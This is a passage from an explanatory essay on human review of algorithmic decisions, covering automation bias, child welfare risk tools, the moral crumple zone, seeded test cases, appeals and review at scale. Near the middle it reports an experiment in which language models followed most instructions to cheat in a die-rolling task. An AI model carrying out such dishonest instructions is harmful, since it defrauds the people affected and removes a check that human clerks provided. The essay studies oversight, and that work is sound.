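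The newer analysis excludes shallow classifiers, so it doesn't directly measure what happens when a person reviews their output, but the effect of relative skill is still a useful guide. Moderators who can read the whole conversation are more like the birdwatchers, and should improve the result. If they see only the flagged sentence, they have no more information than the classifier and may well be less accurate. Neither analysis measures the value of having somebody who can explain the decision, and that may justify using a reviewer even when accuracy doesn't improve.

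### Reviewers who could check the facts

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test whether reviewers can catch errors in real cases. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. The fault caused some database searches to return zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score.

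De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. This was true even when the tool had marked a case for mandatory investigation and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The workers had also heard the call and could look up the family's records. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), this access let them use the correct information when the tool had miscalculated a family's history. But most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the researchers studied past decisions without a randomised comparison. The result shows that informed reviewers can catch errors, but it is weak evidence of how they would handle frequent or serious ones.

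In a randomised trial in another US county, a similar tool improved children's safety. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) gave teams of about five social workers access to a risk score for some reported families but not others, with 4,681 observations. Teams could ignore the score, and they still had the caller's allegation, the family's history and what they knew from past investigations. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the teams investigated about as many families as before.

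The teams' notes suggest that the tool saved them work on family history and let them concentrate on what had changed, such as who was living in the home. They didn't simply investigate the children with the highest scores. The tool helped most in complicated cases.

This trial tested the effect of giving an algorithm's help to people who already make the decision. It didn't compare them with the algorithm alone, because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams would have outperformed it, but that estimate relies on statistical modelling. The trial also doesn't show that a moderator with ten seconds and a single photograph would do as well as five social workers with a case file.

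Human review had more mixed results in recruitment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measured how fairly shortlists treated men and women, with higher scores meaning fairer lists. The algorithm's recommendations scored at most 0.699. Review by recruiters raised the score to 0.791, but recruiters who ignored the recommendations and searched for themselves scored slightly higher, at 0.813. The fairest shortlists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then carried on searching.

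### Reviewers who benefit from the error

A reviewer may notice a mistake and still have a reason to leave it alone. *Algorithms as partners in crime* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports online experiments that tested this, and the slides *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023) explain the game. One player could ask to take some of another player's 10 units of money. An algorithm also made a request, and only the smaller request counted.

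The slides call the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea". When participants didn't know the algorithm's request, they asked for about as much as when another person was the check. In a different version, they saw the algorithm's request first and could reduce the amount by asking for less, but if the algorithm's request was high, they took advantage and raised their own.

These participants kept the money, whereas a moderator usually gains nothing from a wrongful ban. The experiment is therefore most relevant where the reviewer or their employer profits from the mistake, for example when an insurer's staff check an algorithm that rejects too many claims. Krügel and colleagues recommend reversing the roles, so that the machine checks the person's decisions.

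People can also cause the wrongdoing that a reviewer is supposed to prevent. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments, several of which paid participants according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. That share fell to about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, and to about 50% when they chose the examples it would learn from. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% asked for honest reports.

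The dial let participants profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. A manager who tells a system to "reduce fraud losses" may be in a similar position, and keeping that manager in the loop offers no protection if the vague instruction is the problem.

Köbis and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that people can stop dishonest instructions from being carried out. Human assistants followed only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models followed roughly 60% to 95%, depending on the task. Adding an explicit ban on the specific form of cheating to the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance the most. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind current ones, so the rates may have changed, but an organisation that replaces its clerks with software still loses the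 clerks who would have refused to cheat.

### The moral crumple zone

Holding someone responsible for a decision is only fair if they could have changed it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed it.

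One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the pipes. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but newspapers concentrated on their errors and gave much less attention to the plant's design and management.

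Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed," but he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, only about 28% of the matches approved by even the careful reviewer from the earlier example would be right. The detective should have investigated properly, but the chief chose to give officers a tool with that error rate.

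Reviewers may not feel responsible for these decisions even when others blame them. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed, and those who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less about the situation and had contributed less to the crash. An employer that gives reviewers no real choice may therefore make them less motivated to look for mistakes.

Blame doesn't always fall on the reviewer. The Tumbler Ridge families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, not the staff who read the conversations.

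### Ways to organise a review

An operator can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's verdict. Green reports that this can improve joint decisions, because people have to think about the case before they have an answer to agree with. This is harder to do with flagged messages, since a reviewer who opens a queue of them already knows the verdict. The operator would have to mix in messages that the software had not flagged, which takes extra time.

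Asking for missing facts addresses the cause of many errors more directly. The Allegheny workers and the social work teams both had information beyond the score and used it well. ClarifyDelphi showed that software can help choose which question to ask. In the fathers' cases, the useful question was why they had taken the photographs, and a doctor's message could have confirmed the answer. But a question also warns a guilty person, who may delete evidence, so in the most serious cases a company may have to leave the questioning to the police.

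Operators can also let software handle clear cases and send uncertain ones to people. According to *HateBuffer* (2025), YouTube and Spotify do this with comments. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a medical study in which such sorting led to more accurate diagnoses than either people or software alone. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and software that divided the work also did better, though other features of those experiments may explain this correlation.

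The method relies on the software being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. A shallow classifier may give a harmless medical photograph a very high score because nothing in the picture suggests an innocent explanation. Severe sanctions therefore need human review even when the score is high.

Operators could test whether reviewers are paying attention by hiding seeded test cases, which have known answers, among the real items. If an operator added 50 known false alarms to a reviewer's queue, the independent reviewer in the earlier calculation would reject about 45, and the one who follows the machine 80% of the time would reject about nine. The operator would need to include real violations too, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting every flag.

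The Allegheny fault was in effect an accidental test of this kind, and it provided evidence that would have been hard to get otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier write that expert testimony currently seems to be the only workable way to prove automation bias in legal disputes. Seeded cases could give those experts something to measure. Such cases work best where people agree on the answer, such as whether a message is a quotation from a play, and less well for disputed moral judgements.

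Reviewers also need enough time. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice, and other research in which having to justify decisions to others made them rely on it less. *Power Echoes* (2026) reports that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement. One person would need about three hours to review the 1,099 flags in the example at ten seconds each, and about 92 hours at five minutes each. The longer review would still be possible for a platform with a million items to manage.

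An appeal to a different person gives the accused a chance to supply facts that the first reviewer didn't have. But Green points out that appealing puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, and many lack the knowledge or money to do it. If the first review leaves 100 innocent people with a sanction and only 25 appeal, a second reviewer who corrects 90% of mistakes will clear about 22 or 23, and the other 77 or so will remain sanctioned.

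The sanction can also cause harm while the appeal is pending. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares six systems and rates appeals more highly if they suspend the sanction during the review, and most highly if the state also bears the cost of its mistakes. A platform could likewise let a suspended user download their files and receive security codes until the appeal is decided.

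### When there is too much to review

The strongest practical objection to human review is that people can't keep up with the volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that rules on human review assume reviewers can scrutinise everything they approve, however much there is. It cites academic publishing as a warning, because an estimated 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, were entirely AI-generated. If an organisation gives reviewers more work than they can do, they may hand the review to a machine while still appearing to do it themselves.

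The seriousness of this objection depends on what people have to review. Spending ten seconds on each of the million items in the example would take almost 2,800 hours, but reviewing only the flagged ones would take about three. Platforms already divide the work this way. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* treats labels that appear within seconds as probably automatic, and those that take hours or days as a sign of human involvement. Delay is only a rough guide, because a post can wait all day before a reviewer spends ten seconds on it.

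Gates are harder to combine with human review. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, and most of the benefit disappears if a person has to read each one. A network defence that waits for approval may act too late. In such cases, people can stand ready to step in (being "on" the loop), or set the rules and check overall results, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls being "over" the loop.

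Reviewing a sample of decisions can reveal a faulty classifier, but it doesn't help an innocent person whose case isn't in the sample. A reasonable compromise is to automate only what the operator can easily undo. Software could hide a post for an hour or pause a command, while a person with access to the facts decides whether to close an account or call the police.

Green would set a stricter condition. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to publish evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned human oversight works, and the public would have to approve. If the agency wouldn't trust the algorithm without a reviewer and can't show that reviewers catch its mistakes, it shouldn't use the algorithm. This standard could delay tools like the one that reduced children's injuries, because agencies often can't get good evidence without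 trying a tool first. A limited trial that leaves the final decision to people, as in Grimon and Mills's study, is one way to get that evidence.
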